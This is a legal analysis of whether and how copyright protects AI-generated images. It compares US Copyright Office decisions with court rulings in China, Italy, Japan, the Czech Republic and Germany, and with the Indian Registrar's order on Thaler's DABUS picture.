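Ladhani explains the different outcomes by saying that the drawing was recognisable in the result and the photograph was not. That fits the Office's first refusal better than the Board's decision, which did not say that the photograph had disappeared. *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), on the law blog IP & Media Law Updates, considers Sahni's photograph directly perceptible in the picture. A more convincing explanation is that Kashtanova claimed only the drawing, while Sahni claimed the whole picture. The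 blog asks what he could have been expected to disclaim, since both the photograph and the choice of style were his. One answer is the brush strokes and the palette, which Sahni had once said that RAGHAV "chooses and creates".

His other two choices did not help him much, because the Board held that picking a single number for the strength of a style is too trivial to protect, and that the combination of inputs amounted to an idea, namely his photograph in the style of *The Starry Night*. Sahni said in Managing IP's *US Copyright Office refuses AI-assisted ‘derivative’ work* that picking a filter and deciding how far to apply it takes substantial creative effort. He also told the Board that he had chosen from "nearly infinite permutations". But a choice among many alternatives can still be uncreative. The names in a phone book can be ordered in an enormous number of ways, and the Supreme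 Court still found nothing creative in listing them alphabetically.

Sahni calls his applications in several countries "legal test cases", according to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic. India at first registered the picture with RAGHAV as co-author. On 8 May 2026 his company, Suryast U.S. Enterprises, sued the Copyright Office in a federal court in California. PetaPixel's *Artist Sues Copyright Office Over its Refusal to Register His AI-Enhanced Photo* (2026) quotes the company's claim in the complaint that his photograph established "the baseline creative elements of the work", including the relative location of the buildings, the sunset and the sky.

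The company claims that the Office acted arbitrarily by applying a blanket rule instead of looking at the facts. That may be hard to prove, because the Board's nine-page decision discusses the photograph, the style image and the number. Sahni would have a stronger argument if he asked why a visible photograph does not count when a visible drawing led to a registration. Even if his company wins, the court might only require the Office to reconsider the application.

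### Choosing a favourite

The U.S. Copyright Office's position is that selecting a single output, such as the best of four generated pictures, "is not itself a creative act", according to the summary in Jones Day's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs* (2025). The Office notes in its report that the European Writers' Council had told it much the same thing during the consultation.

Allen makes the fullest argument about selecting AI output in his lawsuit. The court in *Alfred Bell* suggested that a copyist can adopt as his own a variation caused by a clap of thunder, and Allen reasons that he can likewise adopt what Midjourney produces.

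The U.S. Copyright Office replies in its brief that, under *Alfred Bell*, people can claim accidental features of their own work as theirs, but do not become the authors of someone else's expression by approving it. The Office compares Allen to a home builder who approved an architect's drawings and to an artist who planted a wildflower garden in Chicago.

Allen has some support in the case law on chance. In *Chamberlin v. Uris Sales Corp.* (1945), the Second Circuit left open whether a work must be intentional to be original, and suggested that it would be hard to tell what is intended from what is inadvertent "in the work of genius". Allen also cites *Harney*, the case about the girl on her father's shoulders, to argue that a photographer's timing may depend entirely on luck. The government points out that *Harney* was not about timing, and the First Circuit said in a footnote that the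 case did not involve an unusual moment "fortuitously captured by a photographer". *Harney* therefore does not help Allen much, though it does not count against lucky photographers.

The comparison with photographers has a more basic problem. Photographers who take 300 pictures of a wedding and deliver one normally have a copyright in all 300 before choosing, because they chose the angle, framing and timing of each. In the Office's view, Allen was not the author of any of the pictures in Midjourney's grid, so choosing one would have to make him an author by itself. Artists who work with chance are in a similar position to photographers. According to LexBlog, the Office says it considers whether an artist, Jackson Pollock included, controlled the process, not whether the artist could predict the result.

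A claim to control is harder to dismiss when the user has made repeated choices. A user who goes through ten rounds of Midjourney's variations feature, choosing one of four pictures each time, takes one of 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible routes. The final picture depends on a series of visual judgements, each of which affected the options in the next round. The government could reply that a rose breeder also makes many choices, yet nature still supplies the flower. That reply seems fair if the variations are random, but less so if the user can steadily push them towards a particular composition. Allen described using the feature only once after his long series of prompts, so his case is a poor test of repeated choosing.

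### Arranging several outputs

Copyright can protect a person's selection and arrangement of several AI-generated pictures even when it does not protect the choice of a single one. The law has long protected compilations of material that the compiler did not create. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), the material was a book of revelations attributed to spiritual beings, with no human author. The Ninth Circuit held that copyright does not protect the creations of divine beings, but that it could protect the book if there had been "human selection and arrangement of the revelations". This case is a closer precedent for AI output than the phone book case, because revelations, unlike phone numbers, can be highly expressive.

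The Office had a chance to apply this approach to AI with Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kashtanova wrote the text and made the pictures with Midjourney by trial and error, using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The application, filed on 15 September 2022, did not mention AI, and the Office registered the whole book. It then learned from press coverage that Kashtanova had used Midjourney. According to Manatt's *A New Dawn for Copyright*, the Office told Kashtanova on 28 October that it would cancel the registration unless it received enough information to justify keeping it.

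Kashtanova's lawyer argued mainly that Midjourney was only a tool that had helped the artist create the pictures. Alternatively, the lawyer argued that the book was a compilation, because Kashtanova had selected, coordinated and arranged its words and pictures. The US Copyright Office rejected the main argument and accepted the alternative. Nixon Peabody's *US Copyright Office limits registration for AI-created Zarya of the Dawn* (2023) quotes the Office's letter of 21 February 2023, which recognised Kashtanova as the author of the text and of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement of the Work's written and visual elements". The Office refused protection for the pictures themselves, cancelled the certificate and issued a narrower one with the same effective date.

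The result is reasonable if one accepts the Office's view of prompts. Kashtanova decided which pictures went with which words and in what order they appeared, and Midjourney had no part in those decisions. A comic book also allows many more such decisions than a single picture does.

The Office later took the same approach to *AI Machinations: Tangled Webs and Typed Words*, a novel that Elisa Shupe used ChatGPT to write. It at first refused to register the book. According to The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* (2026), her lawyers argued on appeal that she had adjusted "almost every line in some way", from word choice to sentence structure. In April 2024 the Office registered the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the AI-generated text, but not the text itself. This seems rather grudging if her lawyers' description was accurate, because a sentence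 that someone has substantially rewritten contains their own words.

### Editing one picture, region by region

The U.S. Copyright Office says that using AI to enhance human expression does not limit a work's copyright protection. Film companies, for example, use it to make actors look younger, and photographers use it to remove crowds from a scene. Cases are harder when a person changes a picture that AI made.

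When someone edits individual AI-generated pictures, the U.S. Copyright Office asks how creative the changes are. *Zarya of the Dawn Expands Copyright Standards for AI-Generated Art* reports that, in its letter about the retouched pictures in *Zarya*, the Office considered edits to details such as shading and age lines insufficient. The Office describes the letter more generously in its brief, saying that Kashtanova's edits to individual pictures "could provide human authorship" and that the new certificate would not exclude them. The Office was also open to Allen's work in Photoshop. The examiner saw "new creative authorship" in it, but the Review Board did not decide whether his changes were creative enough.

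*A Single Piece of American Cheese* tested how little editing would be enough. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI image company Invoke, made it with his company's software. His first prompt asked for fractured glass with faces in the facets, a pattern of glazed brushstrokes, and spaghetti noodle hair. The software generated three pictures and he chose one. He then enlarged the canvas and began inpainting, which generally works as follows:

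1. The user marks a region of the picture, often with a digital brush.
2. The software adds noise to that region and leaves the rest alone. A setting controls how much of the old content the noise destroys.
3. The model removes the noise, guided by a prompt and by the surrounding picture.
4. The user keeps the new version of the region or tries again.

Keirsey did this more than 35 times in about ten minutes. He refined parts of the picture and added a third eye, an upper body, internal organs and the melting cheese. Invoke (2025) says in its announcement that it claimed the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, but not the parts themselves.

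The Office refused the application in August 2024 because the picture lacked human authorship. Invoke then sent a time-lapse video of the whole process and an explanation of what Keirsey had done, and the Office registered the picture on 30 January 2025. According to Winshel in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, the Office wrote that it found enough human authorship in the way Keirsey had chosen and combined the AI-generated parts. Its letter also referred to Invoke's comparison of the picture to a collage. The picture had not changed between the two decisions, so the new evidence probably led the Office to reverse its refusal.

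William Patry, who wrote a treatise on copyright, was struck by how little Invoke had to do to obtain its registration. In *Cheese and AI*, he calls both the visible changes and the time spent on them slight, and says Invoke succeeded by demonstrating the creative choices behind the changes. He adds that few people will have Invoke's tools and lawyers. Winshel also concludes that the threshold is not high. However, this is only one registration. Invoke said it wanted to find the "floor" for protection, and it had a commercial reason to make registration look easy because it sells the software it used.

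By the estimate from Allen's complaint, he spent about 114 hours on his prompts, nearly 700 times as long as Keirsey spent on inpainting. The contrast follows from the rule that effort does not count, though it looks unfair. Keirsey could point to each region he had changed and show the result, while Allen withheld his prompts and insisted on claiming the whole picture.

Edward Lee, the law professor who supports Allen, welcomed the registration but criticised the Office's reasoning. On his blog, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, he argues that the Office is wrong to distinguish prompts from inpainting, because someone who inpaints is also writing prompts, for one region at a time. He would ask whether a person has made a minimally creative selection or arrangement "through whatever means". The Office says in its report that tools for editing regions, unlike prompts alone, can let the user control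 the "selection and placement of individual creative elements".

Lee is right that inpainting gives Keirsey no more authorship of the cheese than an ordinary prompt would. Someone who marks an area and asks for melting cheese has not decided how the cheese drips. Consistent with this, the registration does not cover the cheese. But marking an area determines where the new material goes and how much of the picture it can replace, and Lee accepts that inpainting gives more direct control. A sentence such as "put a slice of cheese on her head" determines the same things only roughly, and only if the generator follows it. As generators get better at following instructions about placement, there will be less reason to treat marking an area differently from describing it in words.

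Ladhani proposes a stricter distinction, under which Keirsey's edits would support registration if he made them manually, but probably not if he told Stable Diffusion to make them. This distinction does not fit the case well, because Invoke describes the picture as composed entirely of AI-generated material, and Winshel says that the AI system produced each new or altered element in response to a prompt. Keirsey manually chose where the changes would go and which results to keep.

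### What a copier may take

An arrangement is a narrow thing to own. According to *(Hu)Man VS. Machine* (2026), the Office says that a person's arrangement of AI-generated elements may protect "the output as a whole", but that the elements remain unprotected on their own. No court has considered what this means for the cheese picture. Applying the general rules gives roughly these answers:

| What someone copies | Likely answer |
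|---|---|
| The whole finished picture | Infringement, since the copy includes Keirsey's arrangement |
| The slice of cheese, pasted into another picture | Allowed |
| The third eye by itself | Allowed |
| The first generated picture, before any inpainting | Allowed, since it came from a prompt and a choice among three |
| The idea of a portrait with cheese on its head | Allowed, since copyright does not protect ideas |
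| Most of the added elements, placed quite differently | Probably allowed |
| The same arrangement with every element redrawn | Uncertain |

The small difference between the first picture and the last limits what Keirsey's registration protects. If much of the final composition was already in the picture the software generated, he did not arrange that part, and a copier can argue that it is free to use.

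The Office protects the arrangement of the cheese picture but not its elements, which is less strange than it sounds. Someone who makes a collage from old photographs whose copyrights have expired also owns the arrangement and not the photographs. The cheese picture is unusual because its elements were free for anyone to use from the moment they existed. A reader who commented on Lee's blog found the outcome absurd, writing that the Office treats the placement of the cheese as human artistry but refuses to protect the cheese, although it would protect a slice that someone had painted, sketched or photographed.

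The value of thin protection depends on what people want to copy. The Fashion Law says that Shupe can probably act against someone who reproduces her novel as it stands, but not against someone who rearranges the text. That may be enough for a novel, since few people would want to read a rearranged version. *Zarya* has stronger protection because Kashtanova also owns the words, but a company could probably print one of the Midjourney pictures on a T-shirt. An advertiser who wants only a picture of melting cheese can take it from Keirsey's work without his permission.

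## Courts that look for free and creative choices: China, Italy, Japan and the Czech Republic

The U.S. Copyright Office will not register a picture based on prompts alone. In November 2023, a Beijing court took nearly the opposite position, holding that a man who had typed prompts and adjusted settings in Stable Diffusion owned the copyright in the picture itself, not only in the arrangement of its parts.

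Courts in China, Japan and the European Union ask whether a person made creative choices of their own and whether those choices shaped the result. The Office asks who determined the expression in the picture. The two questions overlap, and the Office doesn't demand control over every detail. But a court that looks for creative choices can find a few of them sufficient, even if the machine determined the rest. Such a court may also count choices that the Office ignores, such as settings.

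The laws put the test in different words:

| Place | What copyright protects |
|---|---|
| European Union | The author's own intellectual creation |
| Italy | A creative work of the human mind, including one made with AI if it results from the author's intellectual work |
| Czech Republic | The unique result of an author's creative activity |
| China | An original intellectual achievement in literature, art or science |
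| Japan | A creative expression of thoughts or feelings |

None of these laws protects bare ideas. Vessia (2026), in *Cinema, IA e diritto d’autore tra US, EU, Italia e ToU*, traces that rule to the TRIPS Agreement, a trade treaty that binds the United States and the EU countries.

### A portrait photographer's choices

The phrase "free and creative choices" comes from the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts. *Painer* (2011) concerned an Austrian photographer's portraits of a girl who was later kidnapped. When the girl escaped years afterwards, newspapers printed the portraits without crediting the photographer. The publishers argued that a realistic portrait leaves little room for creativity.

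The Court disagreed, and listed choices at three stages. Before the shot, the photographer can choose the background, the pose and the lighting. During it, she can choose the framing, the angle and the atmosphere. Afterwards, she can choose a developing technique or edit the picture with software. Through these choices she can give the portrait her "personal touch". They closely resemble the choices Napoleon Sarony made when he photographed Oscar Wilde, and the American and European tests would probably give the same result for nearly every photograph.

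A choice isn't free if rules or technical needs dictate it. In *Football Dataco* (2012), the Court held that the labour and skill of drawing up football fixture lists did not justify copyright unless they expressed some originality, much as the U.S. Supreme Court had held about Rural's phone book. In *Mio and konektra* (2025), a judgment about furniture, the Court added that creative choices must be visible in the object, so a designer's unexpressed intentions don't count.

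European law also ties a work to its author's personality, which American law mostly does not. As Vessia explains, the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets authors object to distortions of their work that would harm their honour, even after they have sold their economic rights. American copyright law gives authors a similar right only for works of visual art. The tie to personality may be why European judges look for a trace of the author in the work.

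A person using an image generator can also make choices at all three of *Painer*'s stages, by planning a scene, steering the generator and editing the result. But a user who types "low angle" is only requesting what a photographer gets directly by kneeling. The European standard doesn't specify how closely a choice must be tied to the result, and courts applying similar standards have reached different answers.

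### Li v. Liu

In February 2023 Li Yunkai made a picture of a young woman with braided hair and posted it on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. A blogger named Liu used the picture, without Li's watermark, to illustrate a poem. Li sued in the Beijing Internet Court and asked for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

His prompts named a type of person, her eyes and hair, a time of day, a kind of film and a camera lens. He also gave a much longer list of things to keep out of the picture, known as a negative prompt. He set the picture's size, the number of denoising steps and how strongly the words should pull. He then worked towards the final version:

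1. The first prompts and settings produced a first picture.
2. He changed the weight of an add-on model, a small file that pushes Stable Diffusion towards a particular look.
3. He changed the seed.
4. He added prompts about the woman's pose and manner.

The court decided on 27 November 2023 that the picture was an intellectual achievement, because Li had designed how the woman would appear, chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and picked the result he wanted. It found the picture original because the prompts and settings reflected his aesthetic choices and judgement. Liu had to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

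The fourth step best supports the court's conclusion, because Li saw a picture, decided what it lacked, and asked for a particular change. The second step is also a deliberate adjustment, although he could hardly have known exactly what it would do. The third step is weaker support, since changing the seed is almost exactly what the Copyright Office calls re-rolling the dice. The long negative prompt doesn't add much either, because users share lists of unwanted features, and asking for no badly drawn hands shows little personal choice.

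The judges also reasoned that Li's picture was not a mechanical result, because other people would enter different prompts and settings and get different pictures. But a difference between pictures isn't enough to show creativity, because using Li's exact words with a new seed would also produce a different picture, without anyone making a creative choice.

The court distinguished Stable Diffusion from a hired artist. A commissioned painter has a will of their own and uses their own skill and judgement, but Stable Diffusion has no will, so the court saw its user as a person working with a tool. That is a good reason not to call the software an author, but it doesn't show that the user is one. The picture may have no author, which is the "black hole" Jason Allen complains about. The only other candidate the court considered was the model's developer, which it ruled out because the developer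 had not made the choices behind this picture.

Chinese courts had disagreed about computer-generated material before image generators became popular. In 2019 the Beijing Internet Court held in *Feilin v. Baidu* that a report legal software had generated automatically was not a work. Later that year a court in Shenzhen protected a stock market article written by Tencent's Dreamwriter software, because Tencent's staff had chosen the data, the template and the conditions that triggered the writing. *Li v. Liu* applied the Shenzhen court's approach to an individual user.

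### A half heart, a butterfly chair and a cat pendant

Another Chinese court followed *Li v. Liu* but limited what the user owned. Lin had used Midjourney and then Photoshop to make a picture of a large half heart standing on water, with its reflection completing the shape. Companies used the picture online and built a real half heart. The court in Changshu, near Shanghai, protected the picture and awarded Lin 10,000 yuan. It refused to stop the companies from building the structure, because Lin could not own the idea of a half heart on water. Lin's claim was stronger than Li's in one respect, because he had edited the picture himself.

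Two cases reported in 2025 went against the claimants. In Zhangjiagang, China, a designer named Feng used Midjourney to make pictures of transparent children's chairs shaped like butterflies. He posted them with his prompts, and a company later sold similar chairs. Feng could not produce the original record of how he made the pictures or generate the same ones again. The court refused protection because it found no proof that he had shaped the pictures through his own adjustments to the prompts and settings.

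The other claimant sued over a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant in the Beijing Internet Court, which had ruled for Li. The claimant described the creative process and simulated it afterwards, but had no original records. The court rejected the claim, holding that a later simulation could not show what the claimant had actually done.

These decisions are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. Unlike the later claimants, Li could show what he had changed at each step. In the pendant case, the Beijing court left open the possibility that prompts can count, but it sensibly required evidence that the person had made choices, since the test is about choices.

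Feng's failure to repeat his result is poor evidence against him, though. A saved seed usually makes repetition easy in Stable Diffusion, but a Midjourney user has less control and may get a different chair each time, however carefully they worked. If judges rely on repetition, they will favour people whose software makes it easy. A dated series of pictures and prompts, in which each revision corrects a fault in the previous one, would be much better evidence of creative choices.

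The decisions also leave the threshold unclear. Chinese trial courts do not bind one another, so a court elsewhere in China could find prompting like Li's too slight even with a perfect record.

### Six prompts in Genoa

Italy changed its copyright law while these cases were going on. Law 132 of 23 September 2025 allows protection for works made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work. According to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), the law adds to the existing framework without creating new rights for AI. The European Audiovisual Observatory expected courts to develop guidance on the law's key provisions.

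Italy's Supreme Court had already given judges some guidance in a January 2023 order about a digital picture of a flower, which the broadcaster RAI had used as scenery for the Sanremo song festival. RAI argued too late that software had generated the flower, so the Court did not have to decide the point. It remarked that using software does not rule out authorship, but that a court would need to find out how far the software had absorbed the artist's creative work. Law 132 puts much the same idea into statute but does not set how much human creative work is required.

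An early case under the new wording concerned "Italian brainrot", a set of AI-generated characters with mock-Italian names. Facta's *La battaglia legale per l’Italian Brainrot potrebbe ridefinire la proprietà intellettuale* (2026) traces them to TikTok videos from early 2025, in which synthetic voices recited nonsense rhymes. The characters include a cappuccino in a tutu, a shark in trainers and a wooden figure carrying a bat.

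*Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) describes the dispute, relying partly on the news site PPC Land's reading of the order. The claimants were a French rights-management company and two creators, one in Indonesia and one in Brazil. They asked the Court of Genoa for an urgent injunction against a children's collectibles company and its European licensee. The products included trading cards, binders, figures, sticker albums and a magazine. The claimants also asked for daily penalties and publication of the order.

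The judge refused the claimants' request on 6 November 2026 because they had not shown that they were likely to own a copyright. Their main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session for the lead character, with six prompts and a seventh whose result the creator had discarded. The session lasted about 14 minutes, which the judge rounded to "only 15 minutes". The judge accepted that it might have some circumstantial value, but called it "not an indication of an authorial work as required by the legal framework". The claimants had also filed an unsigned list of characters and a description of the creative process that they could not prove.

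The remark about 15 minutes makes better sense as a comment on how few decisions the session could have contained than as a criticism of quick work. If European law gives no credit for long labour, it shouldn't penalise speed. A photographer can make an original portrait in a fraction of a second, and Kent Keirsey registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese* in the United States after about ten minutes of inpainting. Six prompts leave less room for creative choices than 624, though one precise prompt could in principle contain more choices than a hundred vague ones.

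The judge's conclusion would look harsh if the creator's six prompts had specified the figure's proportions, face and stance, but right if he had asked for a wooden character with a bat and accepted what ChatGPT drew. Because the evidence was weak, the order is a poor guide to how much prompting would be enough. Coraggio (2026), in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l’AI*, concludes from the case that creators must also be able to prove they are the authors.

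The order is also interim. The judge did not rule on unfair competition because the claimants kept that argument for a full trial, where they could also bring better evidence about copyright. For now, they owe about €8,059 towards the other side's legal fees, and the cards are still on sale.

### The same characters in California

The wooden figure with the bat, Tung Tung Tung Sahur, is also at the centre of an American lawsuit. NPR's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (2026) reports that he appears in *Steal a Brainrot*, a very popular Roblox game. Mementum Lab, a French company representing the creators of several characters, wrote to ask the game's owner, Do Big Studios, to negotiate a licence for him. Do Big went to court in California instead.

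In an amended complaint filed in July 2026, Do Big argues that "Mementum's claimed rights do not exist" because copyright requires human authorship. Its lawyer, Aaron Moss, told NPR that the characters in the game are "not owned by anybody" because AI created them. Mementum co-founder Eben Jeda replied that if the characters become worldwide entertainment franchises, their original creators should share in the success. The case was still pending when NPR reported on it in August.

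According to court records that NPR describes, a young Indonesian man known as Noxa made the character with seven prompts in 15 minutes. The session in the Genoa order matches those numbers so closely that it is probably the same one. The French claimant in Genoa is probably Mementum, although the published order leaves out the companies' names.

Jeda says the figure is a kentongan rather than a stick. A kentongan is an Indonesian drum that people beat during Ramadan to wake their neighbours for sahur, the meal before the day's fast, and "tung tung" is the noise it makes. The idea of a living drum is witty and seems to have come from a person, but anyone is free to use it and the tradition behind it. To own the picture, Noxa would need to have chosen something about how this particular drum looks. Neither Jeda's argument about sharing in the success nor the story of the drum is evidence of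 such a choice.

Do Big's lawyer argues that nobody can own the characters simply because AI was used. That goes further than the Copyright Office does, and Do Big doesn't need such a broad claim to win. Under the Office's view of prompts, Noxa's seven prompts would give him no rights in the generated image. His case looks weaker than Allen's, so Allen could learn very little from a loss for Mementum. Mark McKenna, a law professor at UCLA, expects that someone will eventually get a copyright in an AI drawing, story or song, but told NPR he had no prediction of "how many prompts it's going to take".

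### Attempts and instructions in Japan

Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs has come closer than any of these courts to explaining how to weigh prompts. It published guidance on AI and copyright in March 2024. The Tokyo Ticker points out that the guidance is not legally binding, and that it leaves human input to AI output to a case-by-case assessment. The Agency looks for a person who intended to create something and who made a creative contribution to it. It discusses four kinds of evidence:

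| What the person did | How the Agency treats it |
|---|---|
| Wrote instructions | Detailed instructions about the expression help, but long instructions that convey only ideas do not |
| Made many attempts | The number does not matter by itself, but revising the instructions after checking each result can help |
| Chose among results | The choice does not help by itself |
| Changed or added to the result | The creative changes normally get protection |

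The last two rows are close to the American position, but the first two differ from it in how they treat revised prompts. The Copyright Office compares revising a prompt to rolling the dice again, while the Japanese Agency accepts that a person who looks, judges and rewrites may be making a creative contribution. The Agency's view seems to describe careful users more fairly. Someone who notices that the light is too harsh and asks for softer evening light has made a visual judgement, even if the machine determines where each shadow falls.

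The Agency's approach is hard to apply because it depends on separating instructions about expression from instructions about ideas. "A sad woman by a window" is an idea, while a full description of her posture, the colour of the curtain and the angle of the light is much nearer to expression. Most real prompts fall between the two, and the guidance doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

In November 2025, the Yomiuri Shimbun reported that police in Chiba, east of Tokyo, had referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors on suspicion of copying another man's AI-generated picture without permission and using it on a book cover. The picture's maker said he had entered more than 20,000 prompts into Stable Diffusion, and the police concluded that the picture was a work under copyright law.

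A referral passes a case to prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges, so it reflects the opinion of the police, not a court. The 20,000 prompts may include many nearly identical runs, since even at one a minute they would take about 333 hours (20,000 ÷ 60). Under the Agency's approach, repeating one vague request 20,000 times would not qualify for copyright. The maker's case depends on whether he kept changing his instructions in response to what he saw, and on how specific they became.

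### Two hands in Prague and three logos in Munich

In October 2023, the Municipal Court in Prague rejected a man's claim to be the author of a much simpler picture, made with OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E. He had asked for two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a law office in Prague, with only their hands showing. He put the result on his website, and a law firm copied it onto its own.

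The court gave two reasons. The claimant had offered only his own statement as proof that he had made the picture, and the picture wasn't a work in any case, because it did not result from a person's creative activity. His prompt had supplied at most a theme or an idea.

For this prompt, the second reason is convincing. The prompt's details of two hands, a contract and an office could describe thousands of stock photographs. The instruction to show only the hands is a choice about framing, which counted in *Painer*, but this choice alone is very common. The ruling doesn't show that a Czech court would treat every prompt as a bare idea, and it came from a lower court that heard little evidence.

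In February 2026 the Munich Local Court refused to protect three logos that a claimant had made with generative AI for a website. It accepted that prompting can make someone an author, but only if the person's creative decisions dominate the result, and it found the claimant's prompts too general. This test is more demanding than the one in *Painer*, where the photographer had to show free and creative choices, but not that they outweighed everything the camera and the sitter contributed. A higher court might well find the Munich standard too strict.

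The Court of Justice could settle this for the whole EU, but it has not yet had a case about who is the author of an AI output. Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) describes the Court's first AI copyright case, *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian court referred questions about a publisher's articles. Advocate General Szpunar gave the Court his opinion on the case on 3 November (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). The case concerns whether Google's chatbot may use press articles in its answers and whether developers may train models on protected works. A ruling could therefore change how AI systems may use protected works without deciding who owns their outputs.

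### What these courts might do with 624 prompts

Nobody has asked these courts about Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, so the answers below are predictions. They concern the picture as Midjourney generated it, before Allen edited it.

| Where | What would help Allen | What would count against him | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | *Li v. Liu* protected a picture that took far fewer revisions | The pendant case requires original records | Protected if he produced the prompts, refused if he withheld them |
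| Zhangjiagang | He revised his prompts hundreds of times | Midjourney might not produce the same picture again | Uncertain, even with the prompts |
| Genoa | He made 104 times as many attempts as the six in the brainrot session | The judge set no number that would be enough | Uncertain |
| Japan | He rewrote his prompts after studying each result | The number itself earns nothing | Protected if the prompts specified expression |
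| Prague | His prompts covered colour and composition | The court treated a prompt as an idea | Probably refused unless they were very detailed |
| Munich | The court accepted that prompts can be enough | His decisions would have to dominate the picture | Probably refused |

Allen's refusal to disclose his prompts would hurt his claim almost everywhere. He instead gave the Copyright Office a general description, close to what the pendant claimant offered in Beijing. He might do better than that claimant if he disclosed his Midjourney history, because the Beijing court wanted a record made during the creative process.

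If Allen did, and the prompts turned out to be specific, a European judge could read *Painer* either way. The photographer's choices included the atmosphere of a portrait, and Allen says he chose the tone, style and composition of an opera scene. On a generous reading, he made the same sort of choices with different equipment. On a stricter reading, the photographer created an atmosphere, whereas Allen asked for one and left Midjourney to create it. *Mio and konektra* slightly favours the stricter reading, because a judge has to find the choices in the picture itself, and it is hard to tell whether the shape of a particular shadow came from Allen or the model.

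The answer may differ between countries even when the evidence is the same, so a publisher could need Allen's permission to print the generated picture in Beijing but not in Prague. Courts are less likely to disagree about his changes in Photoshop. If those changes were creative, he would probably own the copyright in them in all six places, as he could in the United States.

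## Laws that name whoever caused or arranged the work

Some copyright laws have a separate rule for computer-generated works that does not depend on who shaped the result. India's Copyright Act, as amended in 1994, defines the author as "the person who causes the work to be created". Britain has had a similar rule since 1988. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* lists New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore as having comparable protection, and notes that courts there have hardly tested it. Under a rule like this, a person might be the author of a picture without deciding anything about how it looks.

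### Thaler's picture in India

Stephen Thaler, who failed to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* in the United States, applied to register the same picture in India on 3 May 2022. His American application named his Creativity Machine as the author, and his Indian application named DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience). He listed himself as the owner in both. Thaler's lawyers in India included Ankit Sahni, who made *SURYAST*, according to Thyagarajan's *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*.

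The Registrar of Copyrights, Unnat Pandit, decided the application on 31 August 2026, after three hearings and with help from an independent senior lawyer. The Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026) sets out Thaler's account of how DABUS made the picture:

1. Thaler trained its neural networks on photographs he had taken, thesaurus entries and English sentences. He also wrote short descriptions linking the words to the pictures.
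2. DABUS varied its own internal activity, which produced many candidate combinations of what it had learned.
3. It monitored these combinations and strengthened any that reached a certain level of activity.
4. An output module turned the resulting combination into a picture.

Nobody typed a prompt, and Thaler did not intervene while DABUS was generating the picture.

The Registrar first accepted that the picture was original. India's Supreme Court requires a minimal degree of creativity, and he found it in the arrangement of colours, shapes and tones, which nobody had fixed in advance and did not appear to copy an earlier work. Intepat's *DABUS Denied Copyright Authorship in India* points out that the finding about copying reflects only the evidence he had.

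The Registrar's reasoning is open to challenge because he first described originality as skill, judgement and creative effort that come from the author, but then looked for creative character in the picture. Frost on a window can also form an intricate pattern that copies nothing, without anyone being creative. The Registrar would presumably answer that Thaler gathered the materials and set DABUS going, while nobody does that for frost. That explains Thaler's connection to the picture, but doesn't show that the creativity in it came from him.

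Thaler argued that DABUS was the "immediate and operative cause" of the picture and that he was only a more remote cause. The Registrar replied that the Act does not grade causes in this way. It requires "legally attributable causation", and performing the last computational step does not establish that, just as printing a book does not make the printer its author. He also held that DABUS could not be an author because it is not a legal person, and Thaler had conceded that it could not own property or transfer rights. Thaler had pointed out that a company can be the author of a film, but a company is already a legal person before copyright law treats it as an author.

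The Registrar found that Thaler himself had caused the work to be created. He had built and configured DABUS, supplied the photographs, chosen the words, linked the two, and started the process. No one else claimed to have done any of this. The Registrar added that owning or developing a system does not make someone the author of everything it produces, because the person's acts must be sufficiently connected to the particular work.

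He partly mixed causation with control. He borrowed the phrase "effective cause" from the case about Oscar Wilde's photograph, and in one paragraph he looked for a person who had "exercised such creative control" that the work could fairly count as theirs. Elsewhere he wrote that such phrases only help to apply the Act and add no requirement. The second statement fits the result better, since Thaler controlled the materials and the machine but, by his own account, did not control the composition.

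### A finding in his favour and a rejection

American courts had never ruled on whether Thaler himself could be the author. The Indian Registrar decided that he could, but rejected the application because the form named DABUS as the author.

At the hearing on 24 June 2026, the Office invited Thaler to enter his own name as author. He declined to do so unless the Office also recognised DABUS as the generator. The Registrar held that he could not rewrite the application for Thaler. The application as filed was also legally impossible, because in India the author is normally the first owner, and anyone else needs a signed, written transfer, which DABUS cannot make.

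Thaler's lawyer, Abbott (2026), describes the outcome more favourably in *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works*. He calls the ground for rejection procedural and says the team had proposed naming Thaler while explaining that the work was AI-generated. He leaves out the condition attached to that proposal. The Registrar had left Thaler free to seek registration with the correct author and to ask separately for a neutral note about DABUS, but did not promise to allow one.

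Thaler appealed instead. Abbott says the appeal aims to have Thaler recognised as "the author and producer", although the Registrar had already offered much of this. Thyagarajan reports that the Delhi High Court asked for a response to the appeal on 26 November 2026 and listed the next hearing for March 2027.

### People who use someone else's tool

Thaler was easy to identify as the cause because he had done all the human work himself. With a commercial image generator, one company trains the model, another may run the website, and a customer types the prompt. Patel (2026), in *India's DABUS copyright test may not work for everyday AI users*, argues that the order doesn't make clear when such customers' prompting, selecting and editing amount to authorship.

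Requiring a connection to the particular work helps the customer's claim to authorship, because usually only the customer knows that the picture is being made. But the customer has not built the system or chosen its training data, and may have supplied only a sentence. If a later decision applies the words "creative control" strictly, a short prompt may not be enough, and the picture might have no author.

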